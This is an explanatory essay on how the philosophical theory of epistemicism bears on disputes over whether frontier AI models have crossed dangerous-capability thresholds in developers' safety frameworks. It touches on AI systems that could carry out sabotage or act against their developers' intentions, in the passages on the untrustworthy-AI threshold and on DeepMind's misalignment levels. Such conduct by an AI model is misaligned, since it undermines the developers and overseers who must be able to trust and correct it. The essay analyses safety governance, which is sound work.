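# Epistemicism and disputes over whether an AI model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold

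## Capability thresholds and vague words

Epistemicism is the view in the philosophy of language that vague words, such as "tall", "bald" and "heap", have exact boundaries that nobody can locate. For example, epistemicists hold that some exact height separates tall men from the rest, but that nobody can find out which height it is. Most people assume that no such boundary exists. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson gave epistemicism its best-known defence in the 1990s.

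The view bears on a practical problem in AI governance. Companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies that set out stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. They define many of these levels in ordinary words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators sometimes disagreed about whether a model had reached such a level, and sometimes could not tell. Either a vague word or a poor test might explain this, but a better test would help only if the test was the problem.

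### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties stronger safeguards to what its models can do. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for those safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. Sixteen companies each agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025 and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework, define thresholds in it and comply with it, which gives a company's judgement of its own model some legal weight.

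Under a capability threshold, certain protections must be in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, gives the usual argument for this approach. Developers are preparing for abilities that do not exist yet, and agreeing on a trigger in advance keeps them from adding safeguards too early or too late. The Forum separates capability thresholds from a later test of whether a model that has crossed one is safe enough to release once the safeguards are working. People who agree entirely about what a model can do can still disagree about whether it is safe enough to release.

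OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest example of how a test leads to a verdict and then to a safeguard. It tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of route to such harm.

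Staff begin with automated tests, and for each test they set in advance a score at which the model may have reached the threshold. These scores are proxies, since a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a beginner through it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study such as expert probing or a laboratory trial. The group also considers how sound the tests were, so no score decides the verdict alone. OpenAI calls this "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Senior management then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. A verdict of High requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before release, and a verdict of Critical requires them during development too. In the 2025 text, OpenAI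 also committed to halting development after a Critical verdict until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with the model than without it, so measuring it requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

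Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests and giving it good tools. A model that fails after weak elicitation may still have the ability, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that early results for a model called Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that from 7 August, before reaching a final verdict, the company required extra monitoring whenever Astra worked with tools. Experts then tested the model on a well-protected web browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI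 declared the Critical threshold met, its first verdict at that level, and described the safeguards under which it intended to release the model.

The August announcement left open whether the model had crossed the threshold. Ruling out a threshold, which means showing that a model is below it, is usually harder than showing that a model is above it. A successful attack is direct evidence of ability, but an attack may fail only because of the testers' methods. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. By February 2026 it was saying that one of its thresholds was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments involved were more subjective than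 it would like.

Anthropic has also loosened its commitments about what happens once a model crosses a threshold. Before February 2026, crossing one required a corresponding set of safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, untrustworthy AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, the policy lists the company's own plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that paused while others carried on might leave the world less safe. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report in which it discusses whether it has crossed the thresholds, and its chief executive and a designated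 officer make the final decision on the assessment.

A verdict still has some fixed consequences under this policy. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and removes important material from the public version of its report, at least one outside reviewer must examine a fuller version. Anthropic has since declared this threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company bases the verdict on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done.

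Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "Critical Capability Levels". A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. In version 3.0, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets the level at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. The levels cover misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

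OpenAI may come to rely less on thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August it promised to revise the framework. In September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Such a rule would apply whether or not the model had crossed a capability threshold. For now, though, all three companies have policies that depend on whether a model has reached a level they have described in words.

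### Tall men and the sorites paradox

A man of 150 centimetres is not tall, and a man of 200 centimetres is. Competent speakers hesitate, disagree and change their minds about some men in between, perhaps around 180, even when they know the exact height. These men are borderline cases, meaning cases to which a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Naming a comparison group helps a little, but "tall for a basketball player" still has borderline cases, only higher up the scale. And if men were lined up from shortest to tallest, nobody could say which was the first borderline case.

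Now suppose that 501 men stand in a row. The shortest measures 1,500 millimetres, the tallest 2,000, and each is one millimetre taller than the man before him. This is a sorites series, a row of cases from clearly no to clearly yes in which neighbours differ very little. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version of the puzzle, which tradition credits to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC, concerned grains of sand or wheat. With heights in place of grains, the argument runs:

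1. A man 1,500 millimetres in height is not tall.
2. For every height *n* in the row below 2,000, if a man of *n* millimetres is not tall, then a man of *n* + 1 millimetres is not tall.
3. Therefore, a man 2,000 millimetres in height is not tall.

The conclusion follows from applying line 2 repeatedly. A man of 1,500 millimetres is not tall, so by line 2 a man of 1,501 millimetres is not tall, and after 500 such steps it follows that a man of two metres is not tall. Line 1 is plainly true, and line 2 looks true because a millimetre seems far too little to make a man tall, but line 3 is false.

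The obvious suspect is line 2, but denying it has a price. In classical logic, to deny that something holds for every height is to assert that it fails for at least one. Write T(*n*) for "a man of *n* millimetres is tall", and the denial of line 2 is equivalent to this:

There is an *n* such that T(*n*) is false and T(*n* + 1) is true.

Suppose a row of men runs from one who is clearly not tall to one who clearly is, each a millimetre taller than the last. A cutoff is the point in such a sorites series at which a word, here "tall", starts to apply. Anyone who keeps classical logic and agrees about the first and last men has to accept the sentence "there is a cutoff". Epistemicists take the sentence at face value and add that nobody can know where the cutoff lies. Their rivals either give up classical logic or interpret the sentence so that it can be true without any particular millimetre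 being the cutoff.

Training an AI model can produce something close to such a row. Developers save copies of the model as training proceeds, and two neighbouring copies may barely differ in ability. Suppose the earliest copy clearly gives a beginner no significant help with a weapon, and the last clearly gives significant help. It is hard to believe that any single small step of training made the help significant. But under a safety framework, stronger safeguards are either due or not, so the developer must start applying them at some particular copy. The parallel is imperfect, because abilities do not always grow smoothly. If a model jumps from useless to expert between one copy and the next, there are no borderline cases, so the vagueness of "significant" does not matter.

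### Four reasons for not knowing

People may be unable to say whether a word applies because they lack facts about the case, not because the word is vague. Suppose nobody in a house knows whether a jar holds more than 300 coins. The question is exact, and anyone could answer it by counting the coins. An evaluator who has not yet tested a model, or has tested it badly, is in the same position, except that testing may take months and be expensive.

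Ambiguity differs from vagueness. A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. Suppose that a town empties its bins every Monday and Thursday, and two neighbours argue over whether the collections are "biweekly". They are if the word means twice a week, but not if it means once every two weeks. The neighbours agree about when the bins are emptied, so they can settle the argument by saying which meaning they have in mind. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its automated-research threshold in this way, after readers noticed that one phrase could refer either to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers.

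Neither remedy works for vagueness. If a man measures exactly 180 centimetres, everyone has seen the tape, and everyone means "tall for an adult man in this country", they may still be unable to say whether he is tall. A finer measurement would not help, and there is no second meaning to set aside. They could agree to count every man over 182 centimetres as tall, and that might be sensible for buying a bed or designing a doorway, but they would have chosen a cutoff without discovering where the ordinary meaning of "tall" places one.

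Finally, people may not agree on a standard of proof. A couple driving to the airport cannot remember whether they locked the front door. "Locked" is clear enough, and both have the same faint memory of turning the key. He thinks the memory is good enough and wants to drive on, but she wants to go back and check. Like the people with the jar, they are missing a fact, but they are arguing about how sure they need to be before driving on, which depends on whether a burglary or a missed flight would be worse. Anthropic concedes that developers face the same difficulty, since one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

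A single dispute can arise for several of these reasons at once. To isolate vagueness, we can consider evaluators who know everything about what a model can do and how people would fare with its help, and who have agreed on one reading of the threshold and on how much evidence a verdict needs. If they could now give a verdict, the original problem was measurement, wording or standards. If they still could not, the remaining problem is vagueness, which is what epistemicists and their rivals disagree about. According to epistemicists, even these evaluators are missing a fact, though no test could supply it.

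Real evaluators are far from that position, but some of them know a great deal. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive non-public data when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. When informed people cannot settle whether a model has crossed a line, is there a fact that none of them can know?

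## Which words in the thresholds are vague

If a threshold were exact, better information could in principle settle whether any model had crossed it, and epistemicists and their rivals would have nothing to disagree about. The thresholds now in force are less exact. A single sentence may combine a vague word, an ambiguous word and an exact requirement that nobody has a good way to test.

### The current wording

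In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for known weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

"Significantly" is vague in the same way as "tall". Suppose 10% of novices can complete a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for weapons work. If 11% can do it with a model's help, the model has not helped significantly, and if 60% can, it has. At 20% or 25%, careful people may hesitate even if they have perfect trial results. The word is also ambiguous, because statisticians call a difference significant when chance is unlikely to explain it, however small the difference. In that sense, a rise from 10% to 11% would be significant in a trial with 10,000 people in each group, while a rise from 10% to 40% would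 not be in a trial with ten in each. Anthropic presumably means the size of the effect, but "help" does not specify what to measure, since a model might halve the time novices need without raising the share who succeed.

What counts as "basic" in "basic technical backgrounds" varies with the work. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which covers both a microbiologist with two years of lab experience and a mathematician with none. One team of testers could recruit microbiologists and another mathematicians, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either team misreading the policy.

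To cross the threshold for novel weapons, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic makes this phrase more precise by describing what the model would let a well-resourced team do. The team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whom it would otherwise need. Footnotes suggest that the "small number" is in the hundreds, and describe a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The threshold is still somewhat vague because Anthropic does not say how often the team would have to succeed. Measurement is a larger problem, because the decisive trial would require a team to build a weapon.

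Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the same threshold covered models that could "significantly help" teams with moderate resources and expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The newer wording requires more help from the model, which must be able to replace a top specialist, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. A model could therefore meet one version and not the other.

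Almost all of the threshold for untrustworthy AI systems is vague. It applies to systems that people rely on "highly", that have "extensive" access to sensitive assets and "moderate" capacity to act on their own, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "substantially" higher odds of a later catastrophe.

The automated-research threshold has two alternative conditions. One is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is fairly exact, because "fully" and "all" allow far fewer borderline cases than "significantly" does, but it is hard to measure, because a company cannot easily have its whole research staff stop work for a test. The other condition, "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, is plainly vague, and Anthropic has tried several times to define it.

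OpenAI also uses "significantly" in its definition of the High level, but applies it to the risk of severe harm instead of the help a model gives. Risk depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, so a model could help a great deal and raise the risk only a little. The Critical level depends on the word "new", which is vague because any route to severe harm resembles earlier ones in some respects. OpenAI's rough figures for severe harm narrow the range of borderline cases considerably, although someone still has to forecast how many people would die. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and deals with the specific figures in laws such as California's in separate documents.

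Google DeepMind's general definition of a Critical Capability Level refers to a "heightened" risk of severe harm. "Heightened" is precise if it covers any increase in risk, but the company can hardly mean that a one-in-a-billion increase is enough, so it needs to say how large the increase must be. Its method of finding the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause such harm is less exact than it looks, because the result depends on which harms count as severe.

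### A series of small releases

Vague words cause a particular difficulty when a developer releases many models, each slightly better than the last. Suppose that model 0 gives novices no help with the laboratory exercise, so 10% complete it, and that each later release raises the figure by two percentage points. With model 20, half of them succeed. The releases form a sorites series:

1. Model 0 does not significantly help novices.
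2. For every release *k* before model 20, if model *k* does not significantly help novices, neither does model *k* + 1.
3. Therefore, model 20 does not significantly help novices.

No developer would defend the conclusion, but a developer could rely on the second line without stating it. For each new model, staff would reason that it is not significantly more capable than the previous one, that the previous one was below the threshold, and that the new one must therefore be below it too. The developer could pass the threshold without noticing even if every comparison were correct.

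An exact number would not prevent this. Suppose the developer re-examines a model only if it scores more than five percentage points above its predecessor. If each release gains two points, no release triggers a re-examination, even as the success rate climbs from 10% to 50%. The mistake is comparing each model with the one just before it. If the developer compares every release with model 0, the gap at model 20 is 40 points, which is clearly significant. The word "significantly" would still leave doubt about which release crossed the threshold, but only within a limited part of the series.

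Anthropic has a rule of this kind for deciding when to publish a new risk analysis between its regular reports. One trigger is the public release of a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. If Anthropic releases a slightly better model without analysing it, that model does not become the new point of comparison, so small gains add up until they are large enough to trigger an analysis. This protection would weaken if the company published a brief analysis of each release that mostly referred back to the one before, because each model would then count as analysed and the point of comparison would move up with every release. The full Risk Reports provide a regular occasion to assess the accumulated gains.

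In an earlier commitment, made when it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. "Clearly" is vague, but the point of comparison was fixed, so a long run of small improvements could not have postponed the report forever.

### Three versions of one threshold

Anthropic's automated-research threshold has had three definitions in 2026. Under version 3.0, the company would treat the threshold as crossed once a model could compress into one year what would have been two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

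Readers found this phrase ambiguous because it could refer to either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. If researchers get through twice as much work but have to wait for computers to run their experiments, progress may speed up by much less than a factor of two. People who agreed on these facts could therefore have disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) removed the ambiguity by specifying the pace of progress.

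The same revision, version 3.1, also added the alternative condition about replacing the whole research staff, required a plausible link between the faster progress and automation, and replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The revision settled the threshold's meaning but made it harder to measure. Progress from 2018 to 2024 is on record, even if people measure it differently, but nobody can observe how fast the field would be moving now if researchers had no AI to help them.

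| Version | In force from | Progress must be twice as fast as | If the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | the pace of 2018 to 2024 | no condition |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | the pace expected without significant AI contributions | it "could" accelerate further |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | that expected pace, and also the fastest extended pace observed without such contributions | it "seems likely" to accelerate further |

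Version 3.4 came out of a question about what would happen if progress were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Suppose AI developers achieved a ninefold gain last year and another this year, but this year's gain would have been only threefold without AI tools. Two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what Anthropic would have expected without it, which meets the 3.1 comparison. Under 3.4, if ninefold was also the fastest extended pace before AI contributed significantly, the company would need to see or expect a much faster pace.

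Anthropic says that a steady trend of this sort might continue, with AI making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the better AI speeds up development again. Anthropic concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

### What it means to double progress

In Anthropic's example of a doubling, developers in a baseline year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold gain in what Anthropic calls "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The gains multiply, so the result is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

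If a baseline year brings a gain of *g* and the year under examination brings a gain of *G*, the number of baseline years packed into that year is:

*r* = log *G* / log *g*

For a gain of 81 against a baseline of 9, *r* is exactly 2.

"Double" is therefore a precise word, but the baseline is less precise. Past progress counts towards it only if AI made no "significant" contribution, and AI's help to researchers has grown gradually. Suppose the fastest early stretch brought an eightfold yearly gain, and a later stretch, when AI was already helping a little, brought a tenfold gain. An 81-fold year is about 2.11 times the fastest past pace if the baseline excludes the later stretch, and about 1.91 times if it includes it. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every measurement and still reach different verdicts because they disagree about whether a little help was significant. Anthropic requires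 the baseline to cover at least three generations of models, which prevents a single unusually fast year from setting it but doesn't settle how much help is significant.

The phrase "aggregate capabilities" is also unclear, mainly because it is ambiguous. Anthropic uses effective scaleup in its example, but the definition of the threshold does not name a measure. An index built from benchmark scores might give a different answer, especially in a year when models became much better at programming but hardly any better at designing experiments. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by naming an index and the weight of each ability within it.

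The doubling must also be "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, so growth from extra staff or computing power does not qualify. If a company used 27 times as much computing power in a year and its methods became three times as effective, it would have an 81-fold gain, but the 27-fold increase in computing power would have come from spending.

In real cases, several causes would act together, and "attributable" then has more than one meaning. For example, AI tools alone might raise the pace of progress by 20% and extra computing power alone by 30%, while the two together double it. AI accounts for 20 points of the 100-point rise if evaluators count what it adds on its own, but 70 if they count how much of the rise would disappear without it. Both methods are exact, but evaluators who have chosen one still have to decide whether the resulting share is "substantial",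 which is a vague word.

Other words in the definition set a standard of proof without specifying how high it is. It need only be "plausible" that automation explains the doubling, and one evaluator may find a 10% chance plausible while another wants 40%. Anthropic may also either observe the doubling or "expect" it. Zinner gives a good reason for allowing expectations: by the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research behind the new models has already happened.

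Even people within one company can interpret a threshold differently. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a staff survey about an older threshold, which concerned replacing entry-level researchers. Some employees at first gave answers that pointed to higher risk. Anthropic followed up and reported that these employees had either been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

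### The case for flexible wording

Developers can reasonably defend loose language on the grounds that exact tests go out of date. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, called for testers to use 1% of computing power on elicitation, and set a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped or relaxed all three. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or flag danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also said that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

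Anthropic's first year under the policy supports part of this defence. The company reported finishing one round of tests three days late and using the extra time to improve its elicitation. It also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with ones it considered better, although one reading of the rules required a formal policy change first. In both cases the exact rule conflicted with better testing. But because the deadline was exact, everyone could see that the company had missed it.

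The defence works better for tests than for thresholds. A developer could state the level of ability that matters and still leave testers free to improve their methods. For instance, the threshold could be that half of a specified group of novices complete a specified exercise. The exercise might turn out to be a poor guide to real danger, and the developer would then need to revise it. But outsiders can see what has changed when a developer revises a stated number in public, whereas they can't if the number was left open. Anthropic hopes that its recommendations for the industry will become "increasingly specific over time".

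In December 2025, outside assessors Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave the frameworks of twelve companies low scores, between 8% and 35% with a median of 18%. Overall scores like these do not show how much of the shortfall comes from vague wording and how much from weak commitments, which clearer wording would not strengthen.

Loose wording also gives more power to whoever interprets it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as a welcome gain in transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. Under Anthropic's policy, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If that officer had to decide whether a 25% success rate among novices was "significant" help, most people would see the decision as a choice about where to draw the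 line. An epistemicist would say that the line already exists and that the officer might put the model on the wrong side of it.

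## Williamson's case for sharp cutoffs that nobody can know

An epistemicist who thinks that "significant" already has an exact boundary must explain why anyone should believe in it, since no English speaker remembers setting it. The epistemicist must also explain why people cannot find the boundary even when they can measure a man's height to the millimetre, or a model's effect on novices to the percentage point. Timothy Williamson tried to explain both in his 1994 book *Vagueness* and has refined his answers since. The American philosopher Roy Sorensen has defended the same view with different arguments.

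### The argument from truth

Williamson's best-known argument is a proof that nobody can consistently deny bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Take Sam, who measures 180 centimetres, and let *P* stand for "Sam is tall". An opponent of bivalence might think that Sam is a borderline case, and that neither *P* nor its negation is true. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, set out how Williamson derives a contradiction from this:

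1. It is not the case that either "*P*" is true or "not-*P*" is true.
2. "*P*" is true if and only if *P*, and "not-*P*" is true if and only if not-*P*.
3. Therefore, it is not the case that either *P* or not-*P*.
4. Therefore, not-*P*, and also not-not-*P*.

Line 1 is the opponent's own claim. Line 3 replaces each phrase about truth in line 1 with its equivalent from line 2. Line 4 follows because denying "A or B" means denying A and denying B. But line 4 is a contradiction, since it states both that Sam is not tall and that it is not the case that he is not tall. Switching to intuitionistic logic, a weaker system that does not assume "*P* or not-*P*", would not help, because line 4 is a contradiction there too.

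Most opponents reject line 2, the disquotational principle, which lets a speaker remove the quotation marks and the words "is true" without changing when the claim holds. It is hard to dispute that if the sentence "Sam is tall" is true, then Sam is tall. The disputed half is the converse, that if Sam is tall, then the sentence is true. Pelletier and Stainton consider a logic with a third value, "indeterminate". If *P* has that value, then it is false, not indeterminate, that "*P*" is true. The two sides of line 2 then differ in value, so the proof fails at that line. They also describe a kind of "not" that makes a negation true whenever the original sentence is anything other than true. Someone who uses "not" in this way would say that "not-*P*" is true in Sam's case, and so would never assert line 1.

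Williamson defends the principle by asking, given what "TW is thin" means, "what more could it take" for the sentence to be true than for TW to be thin. Pelletier and Stainton reply that it could take quite a lot, including a purpose and a comparison group, without which the bare sentence has no truth value. This shows that an opponent of bivalence need not contradict himself, but it helps less when the speakers have already fixed their purpose and comparison group and still hesitate over whether to call Sam tall. Dorr (2005) states the principle in *Williamson on Epistemicism* so that it covers only utterances by which someone says something. The critic would then have to claim that a person who calls Sam tall, in a perfectly clear conversation, has said nothing.

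Wright (1994) gives a different response in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. He thinks critics should never have asserted line 1. Two competent people can disagree about whether Sam is tall without either being mistaken, but both would be mistaken if Sam were neither tall nor not tall. Wright therefore treats a borderline case as unsettled and compatible with either answer. Someone who takes this view declines to say that *P* is true or false, but does not deny it, and Williamson's proof rules out only the denial.

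So the proof does not establish cutoffs by itself. The case for them depends more on classical logic, which includes the law that either Sam is tall or he is not. Dorr points out that this law lets an epistemicist leave truth out of the argument. Either Sam is tall or he isn't, nobody knows that he is, and nobody knows that he isn't, so there is something that nobody knows. Williamson thinks classical logic is worth keeping because it is simpler and more powerful than its rivals, has a better record, and fits better with theories in other fields. Soames (2023), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, objects to the idea that giving up classical logic carries a "price". He says people want to know whether the laws hold without exception, not which way of reasoning is most economical.

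Williamson later wrote that either classical logic fails, the disquotational principle fails, or vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Iacona, who quotes the passage in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, thinks we can keep both the logic and the principle without accepting epistemicism.

Williamson also has a thought experiment about speakers who know everything, like the ideal evaluators who know all the facts about a model. Someone shows them a pile of sand and tells them to say "yes" if and only if it is a heap. If they all obey, either all of them say "yes" or none does, since they are responding to the same pile. As grains are removed one at a time, they should all fall silent at the same grain, and that point looks very much like a cutoff. Dorr answers that when the pile is a borderline heap, neither speaking nor keeping silent clearly counts as obeying, so co-operative speakers could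 respond differently without any of them clearly disobeying. If he is right, all-knowing evaluators might disagree about whether a model's help was "significant", and their disagreement would not show that some of them had missed a fact.

Sorensen's arguments for cutoffs do not depend on a principle about truth. Wright discusses one about two clones who grow at exactly the same rate, though one starts slightly earlier. Presumably the clone who starts first becomes tall first. If so, for a moment one is tall and the other is not, however small the difference in their heights. Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finish is as exact as the start. "Is tall" is inexact, unlike "has grown", so a head start of a second need not make any definite difference to when a clone becomes tall.

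In another argument, Sorensen uses a sorites argument against people who deny cutoffs. They may say that a millimetre can never make the difference between a short man and one who isn't short, though ten metres can. He asks them for the smallest difference that can matter. If there is an exact answer, they have admitted a cutoff in a different place. If there is none, they can start from ten metres and reason down a millimetre at a time until they conclude that a single millimetre can matter. Wright accepts that this defeats anyone who claims that a millimetre never matters. But a critic can make a weaker claim, that no man who is *definitely* short is only a millimetre shorter than a man who is *definitely* not short. This claim does not lead to a sorites paradox if "definitely" means something other than "truly".

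### How use could fix a cutoff

Nobody chose a height at which "tall" begins. If there is an exact one, it must come from millions of loose and inconsistent remarks about people's height. Wright asks what in those remarks could make "tall" start at exactly 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches, say, and not slightly higher. Nothing in anyone's intentions or habits seems to favour the first height over the second.

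Williamson replies that use can fix meaning even if nobody can say how. If two communities used "tall" in exactly the same way in the same surroundings, the word would mean the same in both, but it doesn't follow that there is a formula for calculating the meaning from the usage. MacFarlane, a critic of the view, describes the dependence of meaning on use that epistemicists have in mind as "complex and unsurveyable" in *How to Resist Epistemicism* (2019).

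A made-up rule shows how inconsistent usage could produce an exact cutoff. Suppose "tall" begins at the lowest height that at least half of competent speakers would call tall. If 49.9% of them would apply the word to a man whose height is 1,802 millimetres, and 50.1% would apply it to a man one millimetre taller, the cutoff is 1,803 millimetres. Critics object that nothing about the way people talk favours one half over 55% or two-thirds. And if this were the right rule, a large survey could find the cutoff, which epistemicists say is impossible, so the real rule would have to be one that nobody could apply.

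Usage may also favour neither answer. Williamson says that if usage does no more to make a sentence true than to make it false, the sentence is false by default. Dorr notes that this rule will not settle every case. Two slightly different masses of rock might be equally good candidates for what "Kilimanjaro" refers to, even though the name refers to only one of them. Similarly, the two square roots of minus one, *i* and −*i*, behave in exactly the same way, so it is hard to see how usage could have attached the symbol *i* to one rather than the other.

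Epistemicists can point out that words often mean more than speakers know. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it was made of. Wright thinks the comparison fails, and he calls the epistemicist's position a kind of "semantic mysticism". People who talk about water intend to pick out a kind of stuff whose nature somebody might discover, and they have at least a rough idea of what discovering it would involve. Nobody who calls a man tall intends to pick out a cutoff that somebody might discover, or has any idea how to look for one.

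The best defence of epistemicism may be that its rivals are no better off, as MacFarlane concedes even though he rejects the view. They also imply sharp cutoffs that nobody can find. If some sentences are neither true nor false, there is still a last man, in a row of ever shorter men, of whom "tall" is true. If truth comes in degrees, there is still a point where complete truth gives way to slightly less. Soames thinks that vague words leave a gap between the cases they cover and the cases they exclude, but he says he sees no good alternative to Williamson's view that there is a definite answer, which we cannot find, to where the gap begins. The objection that our use of a word is too thin to fix a hidden line presumably applies to both edges of such a gap as well.

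### Words that a few people define

Ordinary English developed over centuries, but a small group writes a safety framework over months and can define its terms deliberately. Philosophers have invented words to see what happens when a definition is incomplete.

Soames's example is the word "smidget". One rule makes every adult below a certain height a smidget, another makes every adult above some greater height not a smidget, and no rule covers the heights in between. Soames argues in *Reply to Anil Gupta, Matthew McGrath, Jamie Tappenden and Timothy Williamson* (2002) that no further discovery could decide whether someone in the gap is a smidget, so we should accept neither that he is one nor that he isn't.

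Soames later gave a more detailed case. The inhabitants of an island invent a colour word, "bluege", and stipulate that it applies to the blue things on the island but not to the green things or to things of other colours. Then someone produces an object in a shade new to the island. Four barely distinguishable shades lie between it and the least blue of the bluege things, and another four between it and the bluest of the green things. Soames says that someone who knew every relevant fact about the island and its language would have no more reason to call the object bluege than not to. Williamson has to say that there is still a right answer about whether the object is bluege.

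Williamson accepts this about his own example, the invented word "dommal", which Wright describes. Its inventors stipulate only that all dogs are dommals and that all dommals are mammals. Most people would say this leaves open whether a cat is a dommal. Williamson says that a cat is not a dommal, which fits his view that falsehood is the default.

Wright compares the inventors of "dommal" to a committee drawing up a shortlist for a job. The committee decides that Jones will get an interview and that nobody without a PhD will, and then adjourns. Nobody would infer that Dr Smith will not get an interview. Williamson could reply that the committee means to meet again, whereas the inventors of "dommal" have finished. Smith is not on the list the committee has drawn up so far.

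So it may matter whether the people who wrote a definition thought it was complete. In *Comments on Soames' Understanding Truth*, Tappenden (2002) asks how leaving a case unsettled differs from settling it as indeterminate. People can have good practical reasons for leaving a case open until it comes up, and Soames objects that epistemicism cannot easily allow for this. But he also holds that people who later extend a word to new cases change its meaning and make claims they had not previously considered. An epistemicist can agree, and add that the word did not apply to those cases before the change.

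Williamson's default has an awkward consequence for anyone who writes a threshold. Suppose one developer specifies only that a model has not crossed the threshold if it gives novices no help, and has crossed it if most novices succeed with its help. A model in between has, by default, not crossed the threshold, so no new safeguards are due. Suppose another developer instead defines "safe without new safeguards", and specifies only that a model is safe in this sense under the first condition and not safe under the second. The same intermediate model is, by default, not safe, so new safeguards are due. The two developers have the same evidence and drew the same two lines, but they reach opposite results because they defined different phrases.

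Most real thresholds use ordinary words such as "significantly", so general English usage at least partly determines what they mean. But a developer that explains a phrase in its footnotes, as Anthropic does with "functionally substitute", is closer to the inventors of "dommal".

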